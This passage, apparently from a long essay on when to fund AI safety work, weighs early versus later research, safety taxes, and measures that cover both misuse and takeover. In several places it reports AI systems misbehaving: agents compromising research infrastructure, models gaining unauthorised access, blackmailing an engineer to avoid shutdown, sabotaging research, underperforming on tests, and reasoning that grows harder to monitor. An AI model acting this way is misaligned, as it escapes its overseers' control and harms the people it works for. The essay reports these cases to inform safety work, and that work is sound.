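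Growth can have a much larger effect. Ord thought that an hour spent early on persuading people to join a cause could produce a hundred extra hours of work later. At 20% growth a year, a hundredfold increase takes about 25 years, and one hour becomes only 2.5 hours after five years, or 1.7 after three. Growth is therefore a strong reason to start recruiting now if the danger is expected in 2050, but a fairly weak one if it is expected in 2029. Growth also slows once a movement has reached the people who are easiest to persuade, and growing too fast can change its values or break it up.

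The remaining effect, *serial depth*, is a reason to start specific work early. Some projects have stages that must be done in order. A vaccine, for example, has to pass animal tests before trials in people. A project with five such stages of two years each takes ten years, however much money it has. Ord was least sure about this effect, because the examples he knew from business suggested lead times of only a couple of years.

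People can redirect money, political influence and committed supporters to whichever danger turns out to matter, so these resources lose little value from nearsightedness about the future. Ord concluded that people should build them up first and leave most research on specific risks until later. A funder who thinks it is too early to research a distant takeover therefore has a reason to fund other work on it, such as training young researchers, rather than ignore it. Ord thought that work on growth or on setting a better direction could plausibly produce ten times as much value. If he was comparing both this work and early research on specific risks with the same hour of later research, an early hour spent on growth would be worth a hundred times as much as one spent on specific research.

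Ord allowed that some early research may be necessary to find out whether a risk is credible, to win academic respect for the subject or to keep supporters interested. A commenter in 2014 went further, arguing that people who do interesting research attract others who want to do it, while people who talk about doing research "attract people who like to talk about research". The commenter also warned that a movement might disband or lose interest before it reached the work it had postponed. A movement with a 5% chance of collapsing each year has only a 36% chance of surviving for twenty years, so if the hundred hours in Ord's example depended on its survival, they would be worth about 36 hours.

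Ord made his recommendation when a survey of 174 experts had given 2040 as the median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI. He proposed spending the first decade, which is now over, on building capacity, and doing more research on specific risks in later decades. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord gave a median of 2038 for AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned, with an 80% range from three years to a hundred. He still thought that people working on AI risk undervalued projects that take five years or more.

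Ord gives the example of writing a book, which takes about five years to have much influence. He saw a one-in-five chance that transformative AI would arrive first, so the book keeps 80% of its expected value. Greenblatt estimates an even chance that AI research will be fully automated within five years, which would reduce the book's expected value by about half. At those odds, a five-year project has to be twice as valuable, if it finishes in time, to match one that has an immediate effect. Benjamin Todd, of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, thinks people can get about ten times as much leverage by building skills, organisations or movements. If he is right, such a project is worth starting unless the chance of its being too late is above 90%.

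But Ord no longer thinks it is usually best to delay direct work, because the neglect of AI safety today sometimes matters more than the chance that a slow project will finish too late. He guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years would still find it best about half the time after accounting for the uncertain arrival date.

Greenblatt's reply to *Broad Timelines* gives another reason to do specific work now. He expects research aimed at early AI to remain fairly useful if AI comes late, whereas plans made for a late arrival tend to be less useful if it comes early. On that view, researchers can work on the earliest version of the problem without predicting the distant future, and expect much of their work to stay useful.

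### Did early alignment research turn out to be useful?

If Ord was right, the people and organisations that came out of alignment research before 2020 should now look more valuable than the research itself, much of which should look misdirected. Some of the record fits this prediction. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the field's oldest organisations, worked on the mathematics of idealised agents, such as how they should make decisions and how they could assign probabilities to mathematical statements they hadn't yet proved. Even people who admire this work accept that most of it turned out to have little to do with training large neural networks. They give MIRI more credit for the workshops and teaching materials it produced when it accounted for perhaps half of all thinking about alignment.

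Other work solved a problem that later technology made much easier. In 2019, Rohin Shah and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov described a way for a household robot to learn preferences that nobody had told it about. If a vase in the middle of a room is unbroken, people must have been walking around it, so the robot can infer that they don't want it broken. A language model now learns the same fact from ordinary text, without a special algorithm. Getting an AI to act on what it knows about people's wishes is still difficult.

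One researcher has said that his opinions about AI and alignment from 2012 to 2014 were much worse than his later ones. He had tried to think of a goal that would be safe for an AI to pursue as effectively as possible. By 2015 he no longer thought this work was very relevant directly, but he still considered it a useful exercise. His early research therefore had some value as training, which Ord would count as self-improvement.

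The clearest success is training AI from human feedback. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by showing people pairs of short clips and asking which looked better. By 2020 researchers had used feedback to train a model whose summaries people preferred to those of much larger models trained without it. Developers now use versions of the method in nearly every chatbot. The early research was done only a few years before it was needed, on systems not very different from those that followed, so nearsightedness should have reduced its value relatively little.

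Some early theory lasted too. *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* describes the worry that training might produce an AI that does its own planning towards aims different from the ones it was trained for. Nobody could test this on a capable model at that time, but researchers helped to work out what to look for. Developers now look for related behaviour, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers whether the model recognised that it was being tested and whether it underperformed on purpose.

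It's harder to say whether this research made a takeover less likely. In the forum discussion *the ai people have been right a lot*, a sceptical commenter from outside the field asked whether shaping a model's character just puts "a nice and brittle mask on the beast". The commenter couldn't name any particular breakthrough in alignment by MIRI or Redwood Research, and suspected that any company trying to make a reliable product would have done similar work. Ord named this as one way early work could be wasted. The objection is serious for human feedback, which made chatbots better products, but much weaker for MIRI's mathematics, which companies had little reason to fund. Even if someone would have invented human feedback later, inventing it earlier gave researchers more time to find its faults.

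These judgements can't confirm Ord's figure of a tenth. If one early project in ten proves as useful as later work and the others are worthless, the average early project is worth a tenth as much. But the average could be much higher if other researchers spend a decade building on the one success. Most of the people making the judgements worked in the field or argued with those who did, and no one yet knows which methods will work on a superintelligent system.

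In January 2026 Toby Tremlett again recommended Ord's essay to readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, and asked whether the community should have invested more in its own growth over the previous decade "at the expense of research". Mjreard, one of the few who replied, was reluctant to second-guess what had been a marked success, but thought the community still lacked the talent and power needed for big problems. Mjreard wrote that it had several times drawn people and money away from efforts that were helping it grow. Ulf Graf pointed to the School for Moral Ambition, which had persuaded Harvard students to consider meaningful careers over highly paid ones. Clara Torres Latorre said her answer depended largely on her view that people who expect AI soon have too much influence on the discussion.

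The best evidence for growth comes from Ord's examples. He and Will MacAskill founded Giving What We Can in 2009, and it now has more than 10,000 members, who promise to donate part of their income. When Allan Dafoe told him about "AI governance" ten years ago, Ord didn't know what the term meant, and hundreds of people now work in that field. Both took many years to grow, as Ord's argument would suggest, but he picked them after they had succeeded and didn't include organisations that spent ten years recruiting and then closed.

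### Will AI do the work more cheaply later?

Ord's point about later tools matters far more now that AI can do some research itself. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) says that an automated AI researcher "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". The company aims to have one by March 2028. If it succeeds, a year of human alignment research done now may be worth the same as a few days of computer time in 2029, so a funder might do better to save the money.

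OpenAI's agents are improving rapidly, by the company's own figures. OpenAI estimated in November that its agents completed 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. The mix of tasks also changed, so part of the increase may have come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate. The agents' abilities are also uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that they failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for running finished models. OpenAI's researchers still complained about the agents' judgement and about "AI slop".

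The steps that AI can't speed up limit how quickly a project can be finished. Suppose a ten-year safety project contains eight years of work that AI can do ten times faster, and two years of trials or negotiations that it can't shorten. The project would still take 2.8 years, or two years if AI did the first part instantly. Steps that must happen in sequence therefore limit how long people can leave a project to future AI, however cheap the labour becomes.

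Google's October report on Gemini 4 Argon found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development, although some parts of the work were becoming automated. But The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that on 29 November Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. Both claims could be right if AI is doing work that would otherwise have required more staff, or if much changed in the weeks between them. METR, an outside evaluation group, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (plausible range 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase.

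None of these measurements is specifically about safety research. AI labour helps against takeover only if it arrives before the danger and people can trust its results. How likely does that have to be before a funder should wait?

Suppose AI will make each dollar buy ten times as much safety research. Everyone else's dollars will also buy ten times as much, so under the logarithmic rule a grant saved until then does as much good as it would have done without AI labour. If that value is 1, spending the grant on research now is worth only 0.1, because there will eventually be about ten times as much research in total. But if the AI labour comes too late or can't be trusted, spending the grant now is worth 1 and saving it is worth nothing.

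If the chance that useful AI labour arrives in time is *a*, research now is worth (1 − *a*) + 0.1*a*, and waiting is worth *a*. The two are equal when *a* is about 53%. If AI made research a hundred times cheaper instead of ten, the threshold would fall only to just over 50%. So the funder should wait only if AI is more likely than not to help in time, however productive it becomes. This calculation slightly undervalues waiting, since a funder who saw that AI labour wasn't coming might still have time to hire people.

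We have good reason to doubt that AI help with safety research will be trustworthy. OpenAI writes that it "cannot assume" progress in alignment and safety will keep pace, and that more capable systems can become harder to monitor. In July it discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down part of its training system and restored it with much tighter restrictions. An AI that compromises infrastructure during ordinary research might also produce misleading safety research, which people would be relying on to decide whether its successor was safe.

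Even honest AI researchers make mistakes that people have to find. In October, OpenAI released a large set of AI-generated mathematical results, and the next day it withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Mathematicians can check a proof line by line or have a computer do it, but nobody has an equivalent check for the claim that a new training method will keep a superintelligent AI honest.

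AI may also become good at research that makes models more capable before it becomes good at research that makes them safe. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview recorded in July 2026, lists the assumption that capabilities arrive together as one mistake. The argument for waiting is therefore strongest for well-defined experiments that agents can already nearly do, and weakest for deciding what to study and for training people who can judge the results. OpenAI reported in September that high-level planning was still a minimal share of what its agents produced, and that over half of their successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved at least one human intervention.

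### At which stage is safety work most needed?

Cotton-Barratt has a more precise way to think about this than asking how far off the danger is. He uses the term *safety tax* for the investment in safety that developers must make to stay safe as they build more capable AI. Its size can change as AI improves. If a developer needs one unit of safety research for every nine units of capabilities research, the tax is 10% of its research budget.

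The tax depends partly on which kind of research AI speeds up most. Suppose AI makes capability research five times as productive and safety research only twice as productive. The developer must then spend 22% of its budget on safety to keep the same ratio of safety output to capability output. If the speedups are reversed, 4% is enough. Helping AI to do safety research sooner could therefore protect people even without persuading companies to spend more on safety.

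Cotton-Barratt thinks the tax is low for the first AI systems that are about as clever as people. Advanced AI needs so much computing hardware that these systems would struggle to build an independent base of power or run a secret laboratory. They might instead try to influence projects from inside an AI company, but companies can watch for that. The July incident at OpenAI is some evidence both ways, since the agents compromised the company's systems but the company found out.

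He expects the tax to be highest when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent. Such systems would be powerful enough to cause an existential catastrophe, and by then AI might have automated capabilities research much further than safety research. Capabilities research is easier to automate because its progress is easier to score, while good safety research may take a kind of philosophical judgement that AI acquires later. Developers might also still disagree about which methods are dangerous, which would make agreeing to slow down harder.

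Cotton-Barratt thinks that by the time AI is strongly superintelligent, researchers will probably have worked out general methods for keeping it safe and the safety tax will have fallen. One commenter doubted this, giving only a 30 to 40% chance that a superintelligence would by default be competent enough at philosophy to avoid a catastrophic mistake, even if it was trying to do what people wanted. Cotton-Barratt isn't very confident in his view, but said he would rather be wrong than vague.

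If Cotton-Barratt is right about the peak, much of the danger comes after AI has started to do serious research but before anyone can rely on it to solve the safety problem. A detailed technical plan written today for moderately superintelligent systems could easily be about the wrong kind of system. He nonetheless wants safety work on earlier systems to continue, because they pose the first appreciable risk and nobody can go back to deal with it later. He also wants more political work now, so that companies and governments can meet a high tax when it arises.

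That political work has serial depth, because officials have to agree on a rule, pass it, hire people to enforce it and then find out whether companies are complying. OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher is about fifteen months away. The company may miss it, but if it doesn't, a law that takes two years to draft, pass and enforce would arrive in time only if officials had already started.

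## Does work on the earlier risk also protect against the later one?

Officials drafting an AI law now may not have to choose which risk it addresses. A rule that made AI companies guard their models better would hinder both criminals trying to steal a model and a misaligned model trying to copy itself to computers outside the company. *Transfer* is the share of work on one risk that also reduces another. If most of the work on the earlier risk transfers to the later one, a funder gives up little by starting with the earlier one.

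Transfer is easiest to measure against what the same money would have done if spent directly on the late risk. In the earlier example of two terminal risks, a grant could raise humanity's chance of survival by 0.7 points through work on a pandemic or by 0.9 points through work on takeover. The pandemic would become the better choice if more than 22% of the work on it also counted against takeover. If a quarter did, for example, the grant would add a little over 0.2 points to the original 0.7, for a total slightly above 0.9.

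Transfer can't close a large gap in this way. Suppose a funder could save 100,000 lives from a recoverable pandemic or 80 million from a takeover. About 99.9% of the pandemic work would have to carry over to takeover for it to save as many lives. But even 1% would save another 800,000 lives in expectation, eight times as many as the work saves from the pandemic itself. So a funder who is going to work on pandemics anyway, perhaps because its staff are virologists, should choose projects largely by how much they would help against takeover.

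### Which measures work against both?

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a plan from Google DeepMind, distinguishes misuse, where the user is the adversary, from misalignment, where the AI is. Some defences work against both. The plan recommends limiting what a model that might be misaligned can access and monitoring what it does, and it recommends similar limits and monitoring for malicious users.

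Other measures carry over less well, and the table sorts them roughly. A model's *weights* are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run a copy of the model and remove its safeguards.

| Measure | Effect on misuse | What carries over to a misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|
| Guarding model weights | Thieves find it harder to steal the model | The model finds it harder to copy itself elsewhere |
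| Testing for dangerous abilities | Developers learn when they need safeguards | The same, unless the model hides its abilities |
| Reporting incidents | Others learn how an attack worked | Others learn when a model acted against its developer's wishes |
| Fixing software flaws | Attackers have fewer ways in | So does the AI |
| Refusal training | The model turns down harmful requests | Little, since the AI doesn't need a request |
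| Screening DNA orders | Terrorists find it harder to make a virus | One of many routes to a takeover becomes harder |

Even good security deals with only part of the later problem. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* describes a misaligned AI as a form of insider threat and points out that it could influence the world in many ways without its weights leaving the company, for instance by manipulating the company's researchers. Shah and colleagues want fewer people to be able to access the weights on their own authority, which would help against a thief, a bribed engineer, and an engineer the AI had persuaded to help.

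Testing for dangerous abilities also helps with the later risk while models are weak. If a model can't design a virus, a terrorist can't use it to design one, and the model can't design one for its own purposes. Once a model might do badly on purpose, a poor result no longer shows that it lacks the ability. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends more such testing but accepts that it may provide "limited insight" into models that deceive or scheme.

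Incident reports are useful even when nobody knows in advance which kind of problem they will reveal. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. An outside tester had misconfigured its test environment, which let the models reach the internet, and Anthropic had deliberately left their cyber safeguards off. The UK's AI Security Institute reported a similar incident in August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and to two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. An inquiry that looked only for a security lapse would have missed the alignment problems.

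Work on one risk can also make another worse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many methods for preventing an AI takeover make misuse easier, because an AI that reliably follows instructions is more useful to a dictator or a terrorist. Anyone who can retrain a model can use the same methods to replace its good aims with bad ones. They describe this conclusion as speculative. The added risk would matter little if misuse led only to an ordinary pandemic, but they are mainly worried about a person or group using AI to take control of humanity, which could also be an existential catastrophe.

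They expect fewer such conflicts from political and legal measures. Less competition between developers, outside risk assessments before release, clear liability for harm and checks on who is buying access should reduce both dangers, or at least reduce one without increasing the other. A funder who can't decide between the early and the late risk has good reason to consider these measures first.

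### Does safe behaviour carry over to new situations?

Refusal training might do more against takeover than the table suggests if learning to turn down harmful requests made a model safer in general. The smallest such generalization would be from refusing in conversation to refusing in action. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested this on five open models. They made matching harmful requests in plain chat and in a setting where the model had tools, such as one for placing trades or one for retrieving patients' records. Between 10% and 52% of the requests that a model refused in chat led to unsafe tool use when it had tools.

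Qwen3-14B, which had refused 75% of the harmful requests in chat, had the worst result. Command R 7B had the best, but this is less reassuring than it looks because the model used a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests, and every use was unsafe. Adding a safety reminder to the model's instructions cut the rate from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen.

These are fairly small models, but *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) found a similar gap when leading models controlled robots, though with few trials and only one wording of each task. Training can narrow the gap. In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), training on written refusals that involved no tools lowered harmful tool use by 20, 55 and 62 percentage points in three models. The training did not transfer cleanly to every model, so a developer can't rely on it without checking.

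A deeper reason may be that the safe way to do a task changes more abruptly from one task to the next than the quickest way does, as *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (Slutzky, Slor and colleagues, 2026) argues. If a drone's destination moves by a few metres, the direct route barely changes, but a route that has to avoid a danger zone may switch to the other side of it. The paper measures this with the *Lipschitz constant*, the largest ratio between a change in the best response and the change in the task that caused it. For a simple class of control problems, it proves that this constant is in many cases higher with a safety requirement.

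They then trained a simulated quadcopter and a language model that handled customer records. On familiar tasks, learning from a careful teacher was about as easy as learning from a careless one, but on new tasks it was much harder. If this holds generally, more training on familiar tasks won't be enough.

Anthropic's own experiments are more encouraging. The company had found that its models sometimes did seriously harmful things in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Nearly all its safety training at the time consisted of conversations without tools. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful option 22% of the time in three such tests, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

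Training the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptation in similar dilemmas lowered the rate only to 15%. When the examples also gave good reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%, and with almost three times as much of this training it fell to about 1%.

The researchers then trained the model on conversations in which a user, not the AI, faced an ethical problem and the AI only gave thoughtful advice. This worked as well as the largest set of dilemmas while using 3 million *tokens* (words or parts of words) instead of 85 million, and the model also did better on a broader test of misbehaviour. The result depended on the quality of the advice. When the researchers left out a final step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles for it, the rate was 19%.

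Training directly on the test cases could be harmful, because it can hide a problem without fixing it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations very different from these it misbehaved far more often than later models did.

Much of Anthropic's ordinary safety training guards against misuse by presenting a model with harmful requests or attempts to get round its safeguards. The researchers also tried varying the instructions in some of these exercises and adding descriptions of tools, which the model never needed to use. The model's behaviour in the blackmail, sabotage and framing tests then improved faster. The effect was small, but it suggests that training against misuse, the earlier risk, can also reduce misalignment, the later one, if the training is varied enough.

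Seven months later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) was much less positive. Jack Lindsey, who works on the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the earlier experiments, in which the obvious method also generalised poorly and the better ones took a lot of trial and error to find. But it suggests that success on three tests with older models didn't solve the problem for newer ones.

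Safety training seems to last through later training. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) found that 84% of the gain from safety training remained after further training to make agents more helpful. But the models had all already been through their developers' safety training, and they still scored poorly on safety when they first acted as agents.

### What can tests on today's models show?

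All this evidence comes from models that couldn't have taken over if they had tried. Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, uses the term "dangerous inputs" for situations in which an AI could successfully go rogue. Researchers can't safely test a model in those situations, so they have to train and test it where misbehaviour does no harm, then hope that it behaves the same way where misbehaviour would work. A more capable model might be able to tell the two kinds of situation apart.

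This is why someone can be pleased with present models and still fear later ones. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (posting as evhub, 2025) judged most current models "pretty well aligned" but said he remained very worried about the future.

Tests can also miss rare failures. If a model behaves well in 1,000 independent trials, we can be 95% confident that it misbehaves less than about 0.3% of the time in situations like those. A rate just under 0.3% would still mean almost 3,000 bad decisions in a million. A company might accept that rate from an agent that sometimes deletes the wrong file, but not from one that could take over by misbehaving once. Kutasov and colleagues say that Claude Opus 4.5's score of 0% on their tests does not guarantee that it is safe in all situations.

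Researchers can partly test whether a remedy still works on a larger model. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude agents develop training methods against ten known failures, including deception and giving in to users who try to get around safeguards. The best methods also worked in separate tests and on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they beat the methods that 28 experienced researchers produced in up to eight hours each. But all ten failures already had public tests, and nobody has a comparable test for a takeover.

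Present tests are most useful if AI improves without large jumps, because developers could then check their methods on each new model before building the next. Shah and colleagues assume roughly this kind of progress, and leave new dangers from superintelligence to later work. If each generation of models keeps 90% of the protection from earlier safety work, 59% remains after five generations. If each keeps only 70%, 17% remains. The first case fits Greenblatt's view that work aimed at early AI stays fairly useful if AI comes later, but the second would make such work a poor choice for long-term protection.

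Developers can repair some of the damage between generations if they notice it. Lindsey reports that noticing it may be getting harder. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A monitor that catches criminals today by reading a model's reasoning may therefore be less useful against a misaligned AI in a few years. Security and incident reporting are more likely to help against both risks, because they don't depend on the model being honest about its reasoning.

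### Could fear of misuse make a takeover more likely?

Suppose the head of an AI company worries mainly about misuse and trusts the company more than its rivals. Whoever controls the most powerful AI may be able to dominate everyone else, so the company tries to build it first. It also wants a system that can defend people against engineered viruses and cyberattacks before too many people can launch them. Because users keep finding ways around safeguards, it releases as little as possible and keeps its best models for itself. Someone with entirely good intentions could therefore decide to race rivals in secret.

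The plan raises the risk of misalignment, because racing leaves less time to understand a model and encourages quick patches, like the training that stopped Claude's blackmail without fixing the wider problem. Keeping a model closed protects against misuse, since the company can choose who uses it, but it doesn't change the model's own aims.

The argument depends first on the winner gaining a large and lasting lead. If rivals are only a few months behind, the winner's lead won't stop them from misusing their own AI. A fast developer with poor security may even help the people it fears by building a model they can steal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that intruders have seriously breached even the NSA, the CIA, Google and Microsoft.

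The company's trust in itself is also doubtful, since its rivals probably consider themselves the responsible ones. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung doubt that any human could be trusted with so much power, and add that a malevolent government could force well-meaning developers to hand over control of the AI.

Even if the company is right about itself, racing may not be worth the risk. Suppose that racing raises its chance of being first from 40% to 60%, and that the chance of catastrophic misuse is 10% if a rival wins and 2% if the company does. Racing then lowers the chance of catastrophic misuse by 0.2 × 8, or 1.6 percentage points. If racing raises the chance of an equally bad takeover by more than that, the company should not race. If its rivals speed up in response, its chance of being first falls back towards 40%, but the extra risk of takeover remains.

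The company's best reply is that the others will race whatever it does, so its own restraint would hardly make a takeover less likely. That may be true of a company in fifth place, but it is less convincing from one of the leaders, whose pace the others are trying to match. A verifiable agreement between the companies would also remove the problem, as it would between two competing countries.

Defence against misuse doesn't have to wait for the most powerful AI either. Current models can help find and fix flaws in critical software, and stockpiling masks requires no AI. If these defences were in place sooner, the company would have less reason to hurry.

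Keeping models closed is easier to defend than racing. Open weights let independent researchers study safety and make it harder for a few companies to monopolise AI, but they also let anyone remove a model's safeguards. A developer can get some of the benefits of both approaches by keeping the weights closed and giving outside testers thorough access to the model.

Officials who hear only a warning about AI-assisted bioweapons might conclude that their own country's companies need to move faster. A funder who gives that warning should therefore also propose rules that bind every developer, such as compulsory security standards and outside testing.

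## When is it better to wait and keep options open?

A rule that binds every AI developer may turn out to be a mistake, and a grant may fund the wrong research. Someone unsure what would prevent a takeover might therefore prefer to wait until the answer is clearer. *Option value* is the benefit of keeping a choice open until one knows more.

The idea comes from environmental economics. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, published papers on decisions that are hard to reverse, such as whether to build on wild land. For example, suppose a forest's timber is worth 10, whether the owner sells it this year or next. If left standing, the forest is equally likely to be worth 16 or 2, and a survey next year will show which. An owner who compares averages now fells the trees, because felling them brings in 10 and keeping them is worth 9 on average. An owner who waits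 for the survey keeps the forest if it is worth 16 and sells the timber for 10 if it is worth 2, for an average of 13.

Waiting is therefore worth 3 more than felling now, even to an owner who doesn't mind taking risks. The gain depends on the survey arriving and on the felling being permanent. If the owner could replace the trees cheaply, they could fell them now and correct any mistake next year.

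### When to postpone work on a takeover

Suppose there are two approaches to preventing an AI takeover, only one of them works, and each currently seems equally likely to be the right one. A grant made now is worth 10 if it goes to the right approach and nothing if it goes to the wrong one, so it is worth 5 on average. If the funder waits until the right approach is clear, the grant will be worth 8, because there will be less time to use the money, or nothing if the takeover comes first. If the chance of the takeover coming first is p, waiting is worth 8(1 − p) on average, which equals 5 when p is 37.5%. The funder should wait if p is lower than that.

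This condition is harder to meet the longer the wait. A 37.5% chance over the whole wait corresponds to about 21% a year if the wait is two years, 14% if it is three and 9% if it is five. If the 10% that Christiano gave for the coming year also applied to each later year, a funder could wait four years. If the annual chance were high enough to make a takeover as likely as not within three years, the funder could wait only about two.

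The threshold also moves a lot when the assumptions change:

| Change to the example | The funder should wait if the chance of arrival is below |
|---|---|
| None | 37.5% |
| The funder has a 70% chance of picking the right approach now | 12.5% |
| Waiting reveals the right approach only four times in five | 22% |
| A funder who picks wrongly can switch later and still gain 4 | 17% |
| A funder who picks wrongly can switch later and still gain 6 | Never |

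The last two rows matter most for AI safety, because few grants are as permanent as felling a forest. A researcher who spends a year on the wrong approach has learned something and can usually change subject.

Building a superintelligent AI is much more like felling the trees. It might be impossible to undo, and researchers learn more each year about whether it would be safe. Option value is therefore a better argument for AI developers to wait than for safety researchers to wait. Ord prefers a moratorium on superintelligence to a pause for a related reason. A pause ends by default, whereas a moratorium lasts until society decides there is a good case for lifting it.

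A funder can invest a grant and spend it later, but an organisation can't save its researchers' time. If it postpones its work on takeover, it can put its staff on pandemics in the meantime. If that pandemic work were worth 1 in the example, the threshold would rise from 37.5% to 50%. Option value can thus be a reason to deal with the early risk first, even for someone who thinks the late risk is more important, if the late risk is unlikely to arrive during the wait.

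### Which plans are easier to change?

The same reasoning can favour acting now. Oscar Delaney, in *What timelines to act on* (2026), applied it to the choice between preparing for early AI and preparing for late AI. People who prepare for an early date have time to make a new plan if AI comes late, but those who prepare for 2040 won't have that time if AI arrives in 2028.

A simple calculation shows how much this asymmetry can matter. In this example, each plan is worth 10 if its date is right. The plan for late AI is worth nothing if AI arrives within five years, but the plan for early AI is worth 7 if AI comes later, since people can then switch. If e is the chance that AI arrives within five years, the early plan is worth 10e + 7(1 − e) and the late plan is worth 10(1 − e). The early plan is therefore better whenever e is above 23%. If people couldn't switch from either plan, the early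 plan would be better only if e were above 50%.

Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at 20%, just below 23%, while Greenblatt puts the chance of fully automated AI research by then at 50%, far above it. They could choose different plans even if they agreed on how easy it is to switch.

The assumption that switching later recovers 7 is the weak point. Delaney accepts that some long-term plans, such as building a community, have steps that people must take in order and "cannot be speedrun at the end". Someone who starts such a project only after learning that AI will arrive late may have lost most of its value. If switching recovers 2 instead of 7, the early plan is better only when e is above 44%.

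For these slow projects, keeping the option open means starting early. Suppose there is a 30% chance that governments will want a treaty on superintelligence in 2032, the treaty would be worth 10, and it would be possible only if people had already worked out how to check compliance. Doing that work now would use resources worth 1 and return 3 on average. Waiting to see whether governments are interested would save those resources but make the treaty impossible. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to prove to each other that they were getting rid of nuclear bombers, so the Americans cut theirs into pieces and left them in the open for the Soviets to see. Ord points out that people come up with ideas like this only after thinking about verification for a long time.

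Delaney leans towards planning for the 30th percentile, meaning the date by which there is a 30% chance that AI will have arrived. This is about 2033 on Ord's figures and about 2029 on Greenblatt's. Part of the case for such an early date is that short timelines offer more leverage, though Forethought disputes this. Delaney also calls the 30th-percentile rule very simplistic and wants people to specialise, with staff at the leading AI companies concentrating on very early dates and school pupils on later ones, even if they all agree about when AI will arrive.

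One reader of the post suggested making a grid with possible actions in the rows, arrival dates in the columns and a rough estimate of leverage in each cell. An action that scored well in every column would be a good choice for someone very unsure about dates. Better security for model weights might be such an action, since it would make theft harder in both 2028 and 2040. A funder who chose it would have little reason to wait for better forecasts.

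### Will the uncertainty clear in time?

Ord's forecast in *Broad Timelines* (March 2026) has a median of 2038 and an 80% range from three years to a hundred. Such a wide range might seem to make waiting more attractive, since there is so much to learn.

Ord draws the opposite conclusion. He thinks the uncertainty about dates is very unlikely to be resolved before the events are imminent, when only the bluntest responses will be left. If he is right, waiting for experts to agree on a date has almost no option value.

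This objection applies only to information about the date, but a funder might also wait for other information. In the earlier example, the decision depended on which approach works, and experiments on present models can provide some evidence about that even if the date remains just as uncertain. A funder who wants to wait should be able to name the experiment or event that would change the decision and say roughly when it will happen.

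Ord also warns politicians against using uncertainty as an excuse to believe whichever date suits them. If experts tell a mayor that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year, the mayor can't plan as though it won't. The town needs an evacuation plan in case the eruption comes soon, and it should start building earthworks to divert the lava in case there is time to finish them.

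Even people known for predicting early AI give wide ranges for when it will arrive. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the *AI 2027* scenario, thinks 2028 is the most likely year for AI that matches top human experts at almost every mental task, but he gives only a 27% chance that it will have arrived by then. Ord divides the forecast by American presidential terms, with 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for later. On this forecast, someone who planned only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of planning for the wrong one.

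Waiting for better forecasts also reduces the expected value of slow projects. Judging by the dates Ord gives, his five-year book would keep 80% of its expected value if he started now, but about 71% if he waited two years to see how AI develops. After *The Precipice* came out in 2020, he thought the critical moment was too close for another book. He now thinks he overestimated the strength of that argument, and the six years since then would have been enough time to write one.

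A late arrival would also change what is worth doing, since the world of 2035 may look very different. Ord suggests that today's leading AI companies might have gone bankrupt, that China might be ahead in chips because export controls pushed it to build its own industry, and that unemployment might be above 10%. He therefore advises people not to compromise their values to please whoever is in power now, or to say things that would discredit them if AI came late. Both mistakes are hard to reverse, so Arrow and Fisher's argument applies to people working on AI safety who might make them. A funder can move money to a new project within months, but someone who has told ministers to expect a catastrophe by 2028 may not get another meeting in 2030 if it hasn't happened.

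### How quickly should a funder spend?

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) estimates how fast funders should spend on AI safety, though it predates the recent surge in funding. It models one funder who controls all the money the effective altruism community has set aside for reducing AI risk. Each year the funder spends some on safety research and some on influence over AI developers, and invests the rest.

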